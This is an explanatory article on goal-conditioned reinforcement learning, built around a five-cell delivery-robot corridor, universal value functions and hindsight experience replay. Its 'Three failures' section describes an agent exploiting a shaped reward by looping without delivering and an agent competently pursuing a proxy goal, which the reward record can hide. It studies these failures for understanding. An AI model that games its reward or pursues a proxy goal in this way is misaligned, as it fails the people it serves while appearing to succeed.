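# Goal-conditioned reward functions and the specification problem in multi-task reinforcement learning

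## Why the right action depends on the task

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains one agent to carry out many tasks. Besides observing its surroundings, the agent receives a goal that tells it which task to do. The reward must also depend on the goal, because an action that serves one task can spoil another. For example, a self-driving car has to make different journeys, so the destination will probably control the reward, and the car's policy has to observe the destination to know which journey to make, as *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out. The goal can also be given in words. In *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025) train robot arms whose input is a camera image, readings from the arm's joints and a sentence such as "Open the bottom drawer".

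The specification problem is to write or learn a reward and a goal signal that together express what the designers want in every context. Even when the designers succeed, the agent may learn to pursue something else.

### A robot in a corridor

A delivery robot stands in the middle of a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It carries a parcel that belongs at either cell 1 or cell 5. The *task* is what the designer wants done, whether or not anyone has written it down correctly. Here, the task is to get the parcel to the correct end. The *goal*, written g, is the signal that identifies the task to the robot. In this example, g is either 1 or 5.

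The *state*, s, is the robot's situation at one moment, which for now means the cell it stands in. An *action*, a, is a move one cell left or right, though at either end the robot can only move back inwards. A *policy*, π, is the robot's rule for choosing actions. After each action, the robot enters a new state and receives a number, the *reward*. It receives 1 for reaching the goal cell, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other step, including reaching the wrong end, after which it may carry on. A reward like this one, given only for success, is *sparse*; a *shaped* reward would also be given for apparent progress.

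In a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical form of a reinforcement learning problem, the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. The corridor meets this condition when the goal is fixed. For example, a step right from cell 4 leads to cell 5 wherever the robot was before.

Training pushes the policy towards a high total of rewards, and in most formulations later rewards count for less. The *discount*, γ, sets how much less. With γ = 0.9, each step of delay takes a tenth off a reward's worth, so the total, or *return*, is

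r₁ + 0.9 r₂ + 0.81 r₃ + 0.729 r₄ + …

Suppose the goal is 5. A robot that goes straight there collects 0 for the step into cell 4 and 1 for the step into cell 5, and its return is 0.9. If it begins with a step to the left, it needs four steps (to cells 2, 3, 4 and 5), the payment comes on the fourth, and the return falls to 0.9³ = 0.729. These two numbers are *action values*. The action value Q(s, a, g) is the expected return after taking action a in state s under goal g and following a given policy afterwards. For a robot that makes the best moves from then on, the values in the three inner cells are these:

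| Cell | Goal 5, move left | Goal 5, move right | Goal 1, move left | Goal 1, move right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.656 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.656 |

When the goal changes, the two action values in cell 3 swap, and so does the best action. The immediate reward does not change: the first step out of cell 3 gives a reward of 0 in either direction and under either goal. An agent that looked only one step ahead would have no reason to prefer left or right. The two actions differ only in what they lead to, so a learning algorithm has to propagate the reward at the end of the corridor back to cell 3, one cell at a time. Q(4, right, 5) is 1 because that step earns the reward, and Q(3, right, 5) is then 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

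### What the robot loses when it cannot see the goal

If g is hidden and the two destinations are equally likely, a robot that always goes right earns 0.9 on half its deliveries and never completes the others, so it averages 0.45. It does better if it goes right and, when it gets no reward at cell 5, turns round. It then reaches cell 1 on the sixth step, for a return of 0.9⁵, or about 0.590. The average of 0.9 and 0.590 is about 0.745. No strategy beats this without the goal, since the robot reaches one end as early as it can and the other as early as it can after that. A robot that sees the goal gets 0.9 every time. Hiding the goal therefore lowers the best possible average return by about 0.155 per delivery, and further training can't make up the difference.

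In cell 4 the searching robot must go right on its way out and left on its way back, and a fixed rule based only on the current cell cannot produce both moves. Choosing at random helps a little. If the robot goes left or right with equal probability in the middle cell, and continues outwards from cells 2 and 4 with probability about 0.7, the average rises to roughly 0.53. Unlike the informed robot, it needs memory, or a running *belief* (a probability for each possible goal), to reach 0.745. The belief starts at one half for each goal, and if the robot reaches cell 5 without receiving a reward, the probability that the goal is cell 1 rises to 1.

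Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) study the same situation on a larger scale in *VariBAD*. Their agent starts in a corner of a grid and has to find a goal cell somewhere in a marked area. The best strategy searches the possible cells in an efficient order, ruling out each one it visits. Its return can't exceed that of a policy that knows the goal position. When the agent gets several episodes of 15 steps with the same goal, the best strategy matches that policy's return from the second episode on, because by then it has found the cell. An agent that uses the common shortcut of guessing one position, walking straight to it and then guessing again needs six episodes, because it keeps revisiting cells.

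Problems of this sort are *partially observed*, meaning that the agent can't perceive something that matters for its decision. Sometimes the missing information is another person's goal. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) treats assisting a human operator as a partially observed problem, in which the robot estimates the operator's goal from the operator's control movements. Earlier work had named this problem a Hidden Goal MDP. Shurui Liu observes in the lecture notes *Multi-Task and Goal-Conditioned RL* that when the goal signal is missing or ambiguous, the same physical observation can require different actions.

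### The goal as part of the state

If the robot is given the goal again and the goal counts as part of the state, the corridor has ten states instead of five, one for each pair of cell and goal. "Cell 3 with goal 5" and "cell 3 with goal 1" are now different states, each with its own best action, so the tasks no longer conflict. In Xiao and colleagues' construction, the probability of moving from (s, g) to (s′, g′) is the ordinary probability of moving from s to s′ if g′ equals g, and zero otherwise. The ten states therefore form two separate copies of the corridor, one for each goal, and an episode stays in the copy where it begins.

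The enlarged problem is a single Markov decision process, so standard algorithms can solve it. Stanford's lecture slides *Multi-Task and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* make this point too, adding that methods that exploit the problem's structure sometimes do better. The goal must stay fixed within an episode, and the agent must observe it. The zero-shot survey states both conditions in general form, using the broader term "context" instead of "goal". If the agent does not observe the goal, the problem is partially observed again and the robot has to search again.

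The policy now takes both inputs and becomes π(a | s, g), and the reward becomes a *goal-conditioned reward function*, r(s, a, g). What remains is to fix a single number for the whole training to raise. Liu, Zhu and Zhang (2022), in *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, use the expected return averaged over goals:

J(π) = Σ p(g) × E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | π, g ]

The sum runs over all goals, p(g) is the probability that goal g comes up, and the bracket is the expected return of policy π when it does. For the robot that sees its goal, J is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.9. *Bidirectional Voronoi-biased Exploration Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) still starts from the same enlarged decision process and π(a | s, g).

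Training one robot for two goals can take less experience than training two separate robots, because what it learns from one task can help with another. Walking, running and crouching all need balance, and an assistant that books travel uses the same grammar as one that buys groceries. A single learned function, called a universal value function, can also estimate Q(s, a, g) for every goal. However, Shurui Liu notes that a policy can get worse when its tasks conflict or when one task supplies most of the data.

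The weights p(g) matter for the same reason. If 99 deliveries in 100 go to cell 5, a robot that ignores its goal and always turns right scores an average of 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. This is only 0.009 below the best possible score of 0.9, even though the robot fails one of its two tasks every time.

### What the designer still has to supply

Including the goal in the state makes it possible to train one agent for many tasks, but it does not supply the goal or the reward function. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) tie the reward function to the goal. They define a goal as a compact code that the agent receives, paired with a function that measures whether the agent has achieved what the code stands for. They note that in the standard setting, engineers define both in advance.

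Defining the reward is quick for the corridor, but on a real robot it involves several decisions, which the survey by Liu, Zhu and Zhang lays out. The designer has to choose which part of the full state counts (the position of a block, say, and not the posture of the arm), how to measure distance, and a tolerance within which the block counts as being in place. The reward is then 1 when the distance is below the tolerance and 0 otherwise. The designer also has to decide whether the episode ends at the goal. In the Voronoi paper it does not, and the agent receives a reward for every step it spends there, so the return measures how quickly the agent arrives and how reliably it stays. That suits a robot that has to hold a position, but it would reward a delivery robot for staying at the door after handing over the parcel.

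*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that the formal objective of a general-purpose AI system is always a stand-in for what its developer intends, and that a gap between the two is inevitable because high-level human goals resist exact mathematical statement. It argues that learning the reward from human feedback also leaves a gap. This would be too strong as a claim about every reward function, because "arrive at cell 5" can be stated exactly and the corridor's reward captures it. The argument does apply to tasks like being helpful, where nobody can write the test for success.

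The goal has to be correct and detailed enough, as well as precise. If a clerk types 5 for a customer who is waiting at cell 1, an agent with a perfect reward function and a perfect policy will carry the parcel to the wrong end in two steps. The cell number, 5 or 1, is all the detail the corridor task requires, but it would not be enough if some parcels were fragile and had to travel slowly.

### Three failures in the same corridor

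When a goal-conditioned agent does the wrong thing, three questions help locate the fault. Was the reward right for the stated goal? Did the stated goal identify the intended task? Did the agent learn to use the goal as intended? In the corridor, the answer to any one of these questions can be no while the other two are yes.

*Reward misspecification* means rewarding something other than the intended task. Suppose the designer wants to speed up learning and adds a bonus of 0.5 for every step that brings the robot closer to the goal cell. With goal 5, going straight there gives a reward of 0.5 for the first step and 1.5 for the second, a return of 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.85. But the robot can also step from cell 3 to cell 4, step back, and repeat this forever, collecting the bonus on every other step. That gives a return of 0.5 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.63, so the best policy under this reward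 never delivers anything. With a bonus of 0.2, delivery is still better, by 1.28 to 1.05, but looping becomes better once the bonus exceeds about 0.27. Subtracting 0.5 for each step away from the goal removes the incentive to loop. The loop is easy to find by hand in a corridor, but in a large environment the designer may not discover it until the trained agent exploits it. Other shaped rewards fail in other ways. Liu and colleagues warn that rewarding closeness to the goal can trap an agent wherever it must first move away to get there.

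An *underspecified goal* is a signal that fits two or more tasks that require different actions. Suppose a robot is told to "take the parcel to the end of the corridor", but the corridor has two ends. If the robot is rewarded only at the end the customer had in mind, it is in the same position as the robot with the hidden goal and can average at most 0.745. This figure assumes that the robot loses only time by going to the wrong end first. If it had to leave the parcel at the first end it reached, it could not search, and its average would drop to 0.45. Better training does not help in either case, because the signal does not specify which end the customer meant.

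*Goal misgeneralisation* is a failure that can occur even when the reward is correct and the goal is exact. Suppose that in training every parcel for cell 5 happens to be red and every parcel for cell 1 blue, and that the robot's camera detects colour. Two policies then earn the maximum reward of 0.9. One follows g, and the other follows the colour and ignores g. "Go to the end that matches the colour" is a *proxy goal*, an unintended goal that earns about the same reward as the intended one during training. If a blue parcel for cell 5 arrives after training, the colour-following robot carries it to cell 1 by the shortest route.

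Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe this failure as an agent keeping its capabilities in a new situation but using them to pursue the wrong goal. In their best-known experiment, an agent trained to fetch a coin from the right-hand end of a video-game level mostly ran past the coin after they moved it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new situation. The colour-following robot meets this condition because it has walked to both ends many times. A robot that had trained only with goal 5 and had never learned to walk left probably would not, and it would fail for lack of skill. The two kinds of failure are hard to tell apart in practice. Shah and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if a little further tuning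 is enough to make it perform that task, and they call this definition provisional.

Whether training can expose a proxy goal depends on which situations it includes. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a training situation non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. A red parcel bound for cell 5 is non-distinguishing, so even a million of them give no evidence against following the colour. A blue parcel bound for cell 5 does distinguish the two goals, but a few of these may not be enough. If one parcel in a hundred has the "wrong" colour, the colour-following robot still averages 0.891 out of a possible 0.9, and training that stops slightly short of the optimum may stop there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that, for returns scaled between 0 and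 1, if the share of distinguishing situations in training is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates, then some policy that training would accept will pursue the proxy after deployment. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, so experiments are needed to measure how often training finds one.

These failures can be hard to tell apart from the deliveries alone, since each leaves a customer waiting for a parcel. The reward record distinguishes some of them. The robot that shuttles between cells 3 and 4 earns more reward than one that delivers parcels as intended, so a designer who watches only the reward will think the robot is working well. The colour-following robot earns no reward on the blue parcel for cell 5, so the designer can detect that failure from the reward record if someone still computes the reward after training.

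## One value function for many goals

The corridor has so few cells that a designer can work out every action value by hand. In a building with a thousand cells, any of which might be the destination, the robot has to estimate the values from experience. Since the early 1990s, researchers have looked for ways to share that experience between goals.

### Distances to every goal

Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, introduced an algorithm called DG-learning for goals that change while the agent is at work. A companion paper of the same year, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, gives a delivery robot as a common example. DG-learning has no reward function. It learns DG(s, a, g), the expected number of steps from state s to goal g if the agent starts with action a and makes the best moves afterwards. After each step from s to a new state s′, it moves its estimate of DG(s,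 a, g) part of the way towards

1 + the smallest DG(s′, a′, g) over all next actions a′

where the second term is 0 if s′ is the goal. To act, the agent picks the action with the smallest DG.

In the corridor, DG(3, right, 5) is 2 and DG(3, left, 5) is 4. Raising the discount to the power DG − 1 gives 0.9 and 0.729, the action values from before. When moves have uncertain results, the two measures can rank routes differently. A route that takes one or five steps with equal probability has the same average length as a route that always takes three, but its expected discounted reward is higher, at 0.828 against 0.81. So "get there as soon as possible" has at least two exact versions, which can differ on whether a risky route is better than a steady one.

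The goal has no effect on where a move leads, so a step from cell 3 to cell 4 on the way to cell 5 also provides information about other goals: cell 4 is one step away, and going right from cell 3 is a detour if the goal is cell 1. Kaelbling's *all-goals updating* uses this by revising DG(3, right, g) for every g after that step. The extra updates don't help with the current goal, but they prepare the robot for later ones. Kaelbling reports that the method learned to reach changing goals with about a tenth of the data that ordinary Q-learning needed. Hindsight relabelling, the subject of the next section, also relies on moves having the same result whatever the goal. The drawback of all-goals updating is that its table needs an entry for every combination of state, action and goal, which comes to four million numbers for 1,000 cells and four actions.

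The companion paper uses landmarks to reduce this computation. The agent aims for a nearby landmark until it is in the same region as the goal, then aims for the goal itself. In a small grid world, this version ran more than three times as fast and learned more quickly at first, but it ended up somewhat less efficient at reaching goals, partly because its routes had to follow the landmarks.

### Paying for obedience

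A landmark is a goal that one part of the agent sets for another. Dayan and Hinton built a hierarchy on this idea in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, also from 1993. Each "manager" is a learning program responsible for one region of a maze. It orders the sub-manager below it to move to a neighbouring region or to search for the goal within the current one. The order becomes part of the sub-manager's state, as the goal did in the corridor.

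Under a rule that Dayan and Hinton call *reward hiding*, a manager rewards its sub-manager for carrying out an order, even if the order was a mistake. Suppose a manager sends the robot to cell 1 when the parcel belongs at cell 5. The sub-manager is rewarded for going to cell 1 and gets nothing for going to cell 5, even though that would deliver the parcel. Most orders are bad early in training, so a sub-manager rewarded only when the whole system succeeded would hardly ever earn anything. With reward hiding, the lower levels can become good at moving around before the system has ever found the goal. A manager also learns from a result only if the levels below did what they were told, so it does not credit an order with a result that came from disobeying it.

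In a maze of 32 by 32 cells, the hierarchy started more slowly than ordinary Q-learning and then overtook it. It did so again after Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, because the lower levels had already learned to navigate the maze. One drawback is that every sub-manager has to learn to obey every possible order, including useless ones. Kaelbling also pointed out that when moves can have unintended results, a sub-manager may keep carrying out an order that no longer makes sense from the robot's new position.

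Reward hiding separates two of the questions from the corridor example. The sub-manager's reward is right for the stated goal, but that goal may be wrong for the task. If it is, a better sub-manager only reaches the wrong goal sooner, because only the manager can correct the goal.

### One learner per goal

Kaelbling's goals were all places to reach, but *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) allowed many more kinds. A *general value function* is an expected return, like an action value, but the designer chooses the policy it describes, the reward for each step, the final reward and the rule for when to stop counting. For example, with a reward of 1 per move and no final reward, it predicts how many more moves a game will last. The stopping rule applies only to the calculation and does not end the game.

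Horde gives each such function its own learner, called a demon. In one experiment, a wheeled robot turned on the spot at random while eight demons learned from the same stream of data, each learning a policy to maximise a different sensor reading. All eight policies were close to optimal after 100,000 steps. A single demon that controlled the robot while learning needed about 25,000, so eight policies took four times as much experience as one. The experience needed per policy should fall as demons are added, but Horde has no values for a goal without a demon.

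### From a table to two networks

In *Universal Value Function Approximators* (2015), Schaul, Horgan and colleagues replaced the separate learners for each goal with one value function that takes the goal as an input, so it can produce an estimate for a goal never used in training.

The construction begins by giving each goal a pseudo-reward and a pseudo-discount. When goals are states, the pseudo-reward R is the corridor's sparse reward. The pseudo-discount is the ordinary γ everywhere except at the goal, where it is 0. The action value is then

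Q(s, a, g) = E[ R(s, a, s′; g) + γ(s′; g) × V(s′, g) ]

where V(s′, g) is the value of the best action in the next state. The zero at the goal cuts off everything that happens after arrival, so the same experience can count as finished for one goal and unfinished for another.

Next, the known values go into a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal. This is a corner of the corridor's table:

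| | Goal 4 | Goal 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| Cell 2 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The third step is to *factorise* the table, which means writing each entry as the product of a number for its cell and a number for its goal. Cells 1 and 2 get 0.9 and 1, and goals 4 and 5 get 0.9 and 0.81. If the robot had never travelled from cell 1 to cell 5, the other three entries would be enough to calculate the missing one as 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729.

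One number per state and one per goal are enough here because all four trips go to the right. They are not enough once the table includes goal 1, because a single number per cell puts the cells in the same order for every goal, and cell 4 is better than cell 2 for goal 5 but worse for goal 1. So each state and each goal gets a short list of numbers, called its *embedding*. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the estimated value. A factorisation with short lists is called *low-rank*, and the rank is the length of the lists.

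Factorising produces embeddings only for states and goals already in the table, so the last step is to train two neural networks. One turns a description of a state into its embedding, and the other does the same for goals. The second network can then produce an embedding for a new goal, and multiplying it by the embedding of any state gives the value from that state. A simpler design skips the factorisation and trains the networks directly on the values, but in a maze with two rooms, training in two stages was about ten times faster than this.

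### Lava World and the four rooms

Schaul and colleagues tested this in two grid worlds. One has four connected rooms, and the other, Lava World, has lava blocks that kill the agent and doors that teleport it to the next room. They scored policies on a scale where random moves get 0 and the best possible policy gets 1. In the first experiments they supplied the true values for the training goals, so these tests measure generalisation, not the difficulty of learning from rewards.

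Three numbers per state and goal were enough to reproduce the main pattern of values in the four rooms. One seemed to separate corners from interiors, and the other two together seemed to encode the room. As the rank increased, the policy became optimal while the values were still getting more accurate. This makes sense because the agent only compares values, so an error matters only if it changes which action has the highest value.

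The experiments on new goals used a one-room Lava World of 7 by 7 cells and described each goal by a picture of the desired state. The networks trained on a random half of the states as goals. With embeddings of seven numbers, they also produced useful policies for the other half. In a three-room version, an agent that had already trained on some goals needed about 1,000 samples to do well on new ones, compared with 100,000 for an agent starting from scratch.

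The harder test used training goals in three of the four rooms and test goals in the fourth. Policy quality there was 24%, plus or minus 8 points. The networks were trained with the fourth room's cells as starting points but never as goals, and they shared their early layers so that knowledge about states could carry over to goals. Schaul and colleagues describe the resulting policy as likely to reach the test goals. The policy is clearly better than random but much closer to random than to optimal. In the Lava World test, by contrast, the random split left training goals in every part of the room.

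They also trained the networks without true values. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, eating each pellet was a separate goal. The networks learned from demons for 29 pellets, and their predictions for five other pellets resembled what demons trained on those pellets learned. Updating the function from its own estimates, without demons, was prone to instability. In a two-room Lava World, this method generalised well from about a quarter of the state–goal pairs but did not reach full policy quality.

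### When nearby goals mislead

Suppose the robot can walk from one goal to another in k steps. From any other state, it can reach the second goal by way of the first, so the second goal's value there is at least γᵏ times the first's. If the robot can also walk back in k steps, the first goal's value is at least γᵏ times the second's. With γ = 0.9, goals one step apart have values within about a tenth of each other, which is why a network can estimate values for goals it has not trained on.

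This argument measures distance in steps, but a network usually receives coordinates or pixels. Two cells on opposite sides of a wall may be neighbours on the map but twenty steps apart, so one cell's value can be as low as 12% of the other's. *Dual Goal Representations* (2025) requires a good goal representation to keep everything needed for the best policy and discard the rest. It represents a goal by how long it takes to reach from each state, which takes walls into account.

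Better goal codes may matter less than this suggests, at least in mazes. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) represented each goal by exact distances, learned distances or a random code for its cell. In a large maze, a simulated four-legged robot succeeded 30% of the time with exact distances and 32% with either alternative. Adding a random code for the robot's own position raised success by about 40 percentage points. The agents apparently needed little more than to tell goals apart, and had more trouble distinguishing their own surroundings. However, the training goals came from all over the recorded data, and a random code would not help with a goal in a room that had supplied none. The gain from encoding position also did not carry over to robot-arm tasks.

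Two goals can also have similar values but require opposite actions. In cell 4 of the corridor, goals 3 and 5 both have a value of 1, but one requires a step left and the other a step right. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, studied how trained agents act next to their goals in an open 8-by-8 grid. Over 20 training runs, the agents reached the goal from 44% of starting points on average, with single runs ranging from 26% to 67%. For many of the failed goals, the policy did not step into the goal even from a neighbouring cell. Goals that the policy stepped into from half or fewer of the neighbouring cells were very likely to have low success rates. Other goals failed because the agent got caught elsewhere, for instance in a loop. The reward was correct and the goal exact in every case, so these agents lacked skill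 and were not competently pursuing a proxy goal.

### New rewards from old policies

A universal value function relies on resemblance between goals to generalize. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) introduced *successor features*, which let an agent calculate a policy's value on a new task instead. The method describes each step by a list of features and assumes that every task's reward is a weighted sum of them, with weights w that define the task. For each policy it has learned, the agent stores ψ, the expected discounted total of each feature. Multiplying ψ by a new task's weights gives that policy's value on the task, with no further experience.

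Suppose the corridor's two features are arrival at cell 1 and arrival at cell 5, either of which ends the episode. The agent has learned one policy that goes left and one that goes right. A new task pays 0.9 at cell 1 and 1 at cell 5. From cell 2, going left is worth 0.9 and going right 0.81. From cell 3, the values are 0.81 and 0.9. Choosing the better policy in each cell sends the robot left from cell 2 and right from cell 3, which neither old policy does. Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy is never worse than the policies it draws on, provided the stored values are exact. They also prove that it falls short of the best policy by at most 2/(1 − γ) times the distance between the new weights and the nearest old ones, scaled by the size of the features. With γ = 0.9 the multiplier is 20, so in the corridor, where no return here exceeds 1, the bound is informative only if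 the weights differ by less than 0.05. The method did better in practice than this bound suggests. A simulated arm trained on four target positions also improved on eight others.

The method works only if the environment behaves the same way in every task and the reward is linear in the features. No weighting of the two arrival features can express "carry fragile parcels slowly", for example. As Barreto and colleagues point out, any reward can be made linear by adding it to the features, but the designer must then know that reward in advance. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) treats linearity as a practical limit for this reason. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2019) combined successor features with universal value functions in *Universal Successor Features Approximators* to get both kinds of generalisation.

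### Where the goals come from

Schaul and colleagues write that they "side-step the thorny issue of where goals come from" and of how to represent them. Unless they state otherwise, each goal is a state, and the agent is rewarded for reaching it. The reward is therefore correct for the stated goal by construction, and the goal identifies the task because the task is only to reach that state. Their experiments test only whether the agent learns to use the goal.

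For other tasks, the goal signal may not match the reward. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, pairs a code with a reward function, much as Colas and colleagues do, and adds a function that sets the timescale. This definition allows the code and the reward to specify different goals. If a designer paired the code for cell 5 with the reward for cell 1, the robot would learn that "5" means cell 1.

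An everyday goal can often be satisfied by many different states. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) give the example "wash up the dishes" in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*. They used Craftax, a game that generates a new world for each episode, so a specific target state would be meaningless. Instead, they defined 512 conditions that a program can check from the agent's observation, such as standing next to a tree or owning a diamond pickaxe.

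They also brought back Kaelbling's all-goals updating, using a network that outputs the values for all 512 goals at once. This ran 264 times as fast as relabelling every step with each goal in turn. It did well on hard goals but worse on some easy ones, probably because a network that doesn't take the current goal as input has to divide its capacity among all of them. Training an ordinary goal-conditioned network alongside it fixed this. The list of goals is still fixed, though, so adding a 513th means writing another test and adding a network output.

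## A robot arm that learns from relabelled failures

A universal value function can generalise to new goals, but it first needs some experience of reaching earlier ones. A robot arm that has to push a box to a particular spot on a table may never get that experience. An untrained arm moves mostly at random, so the box hardly ever ends up on the target, and when it doesn't, a sparse reward gives the same number for every step.

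*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to learn from these failures. If the box stops 20 centimetres to the left of the target, the episode still shows how to push a box to the place where it stopped. The method stores the episode a second time with that place as its goal. This *relabelling* turns a failed attempt at one task into a successful attempt at another.

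### The algorithm

The designer supplies two functions. The success test, f_g(s), is 1 if state s satisfies goal g and 0 if it does not. The second function, m(s), returns a goal that state s satisfies. For the arm, g is a target position for the box, f_g(s) checks whether the box is within a set distance of g, and m(s) is just the box's current position. If action a takes the arm from state s to state s′, the reward is

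r = 0 if f_g(s′) = 1, and r = −1 otherwise

Each step without success costs 1, so the fastest success has the highest return. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a goal g and a starting state.
2. Run an episode. At each step the policy receives the state and g and chooses an action, with some random noise added so that the arm explores.
3. Go back through the episode. For each step, compute r and store the transition (s, g, a, r, s′) in a memory called the *replay buffer*.
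4. Choose one or more substitute goals g′. The simplest choice is m of the episode's final state.
5. For each g′, recompute the reward as r′ and store (s, g′, a, r′, s′) as well.
6. Draw random batches of transitions from the buffer and use them to update the action values and the policy.

Step 5 changes only the goal and the reward. As with Kaelbling's all-goals updating, this is valid only if the goal doesn't affect where a move leads. That condition would fail if, for example, a person helped the arm whenever the target was on the left, because those episodes would misrepresent what the arm can do when the target is on the right.

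The learner also has to be *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn about one policy from actions that another policy chose. The arm chose its action while aiming for g, and under g′ it might have done something else. Q-learning copes with this because it moves Q(s, a, g′) towards

r′ + γ × the largest Q(s′, a′, g′) over all next actions a′

and this target doesn't depend on why the arm took action a. A method that needs fresh data from its own current policy cannot use relabelled transitions in this way.

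### Three bits by hand

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried the method on a row of n bits. The start and the target are random patterns of 0s and 1s, action i flips bit i, and an episode has n steps. Take n = 3, a start of 000 and a target of 110. An untrained agent flips the third bit, then the first, then the second, and ends at 111:

| Step | Reward under the original goal, 110 | Reward under the substitute goal, 111 |
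|---|---|---|
| 000 → 001 | −1 | −1 |
| 001 → 101 | −1 | −1 |
| 101 → 111 | −1 | 0 |

Under the original goal, all three rewards are the same, so they don't show whether any move was better than another. Under the substitute goal, the last move succeeds, so the agent now has a complete route from 000 to 111. If success ends the episode and γ is 0.9, the action values for goal 111 are 0 for the last move, −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1 for the second and −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9 for the first.

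It still has no route to 110. However, a network that takes both the pattern and the goal as input can learn from many such episodes to flip a bit that differs from the goal, and this rule also works for 110.

With three bits, relabelling is hardly necessary, since there are only eight patterns and the agent soon hits the target by chance. With 13 bits there are 8,192 patterns, and an untrained agent taking 13 steps per episode hits the target in at most about one episode in 630. With 50 bits the chance is at most about one in 22 trillion. A deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network, solved the problem for up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. Andrychowicz and colleagues point out that a bonus for exploring new patterns would not help much, because the agent already visits varied patterns and there are too many to search.

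### Pushing, sliding and lifting

The main experiments used a simulated arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. In the pushing task, the arm moves a box across a table with its fingers locked. In the sliding task, the target is out of reach, so the arm has to hit a puck hard enough that it slides there and stops. In the pick-and-place task, the target is in the air and the arm has to grasp the box. Half of the training episodes for this task began with the box already in the gripper, because the arm did not learn the task otherwise. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that the arm could learn the task without this if some targets were on the table. An episode counted as a success if the object finished within 7 centimetres of the target, or 20 centimetres for sliding.

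The learner was DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradients), an off-policy method for continuous actions such as moving the gripper a certain distance. It solved none of the three tasks without relabelling. Adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states led to some progress, but only on sliding. With relabelling, the arm solved all three tasks almost perfectly.

Using only the object's final position as the substitute goal was enough for the other two tasks. The arm mastered sliding only when the substitutes were positions the object reached later in the same episode, with four or eight for each step. Substitutes drawn from all of training worked worst. Using more than eight per step also made results worse, because too little of the buffer then had the arm's original goals.

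Relabelling helped even when the target was the same in every episode. The arm learned faster when the targets varied, so Andrychowicz and colleagues recommend training on many goals even if the designer cares about only one.

They then moved the pick-and-place policy to a physical robot, where a separate network estimated the box's position from camera images. It succeeded in two trials out of five. The policy had trained on exact positions and could not handle small errors in the estimates. After they retrained it with random errors of about a centimetre added to the positions, it succeeded in all five. Five trials are too few for a reliable success rate, but the improvement suggests that the first failures came from inaccurate positions.

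### Why a more informative reward did worse

Andrychowicz and colleagues tried several shaped rewards based on distance, and the arm failed all three tasks with every one of them, with or without relabelling. It failed even though these rewards gave it feedback at every step on how far the object was from the target. The best of them was minus the squared distance between the object and the target.

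One explanation in the paper is that such a reward punishes clumsy attempts. Suppose the box is 10 centimetres from the target and the untrained arm can only push it 5 centimetres, either directly towards the target or directly away from it, without controlling which. Leaving the box alone gives a reward of −100. Pushing gives −25 or −225 with equal probability, an average of −125, so the arm does better if it never touches the box. In some of the experiments, the arm did learn to leave the box alone. Under the sparse reward with a tolerance of 7 centimetres, leaving the box alone gives −1 and pushing gives an average of −0.5.

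The other explanation is that the shaped reward measures something different from success. Moving the box from 30 centimetres away to 20 raises the reward by 500, but the attempt still fails, while moving it from 8 to 6 raises the reward by only 28 and turns a failure into a success.

These results cover only simple formulas that use no knowledge of the task. Other researchers had already trained an arm to stack bricks with a reward made of five carefully weighted terms. Writing such a reward takes expertise, and each new kind of task needs its own, as the hand-written rewards of the Meta-World benchmark show.

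### When luck looks like skill

Relabelling can give an agent wrong value estimates for risky actions. Suppose a robot has to put a box in one of ten bins. It can carry the box to the correct bin, which takes four steps and always works, or throw it, which takes one step and lands it in a random bin, where it stays. With the corridor's reward of 1 for success, carrying is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 and throwing is worth 0.1.

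During training the robot throws 1,000 times, 100 times for each bin. About 10 of the 100 throws meant for bin 3 land there. About 100 of all the throws land in bin 3, and relabelling stores four copies of each as successes for that bin. Together with the 100 original throws, this gives the buffer 500 entries under the goal "bin 3", of which 410 are successes. The robot's estimate for throwing is 0.82, which is higher than 0.729, so it throws and misses nine times out of ten. More throws don't correct the estimate, since they add successes and failures in the same proportions.

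*Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) gives a general version of this example. In an environment from the paper, an added action sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there. The paper proves that relabelling overestimates the value of this action for every goal, and in its experiments the agent learned to choose it every time. This error is called *hindsight bias*. The reward is correct for every stored goal, but relabelling skews which transitions are stored under that goal.

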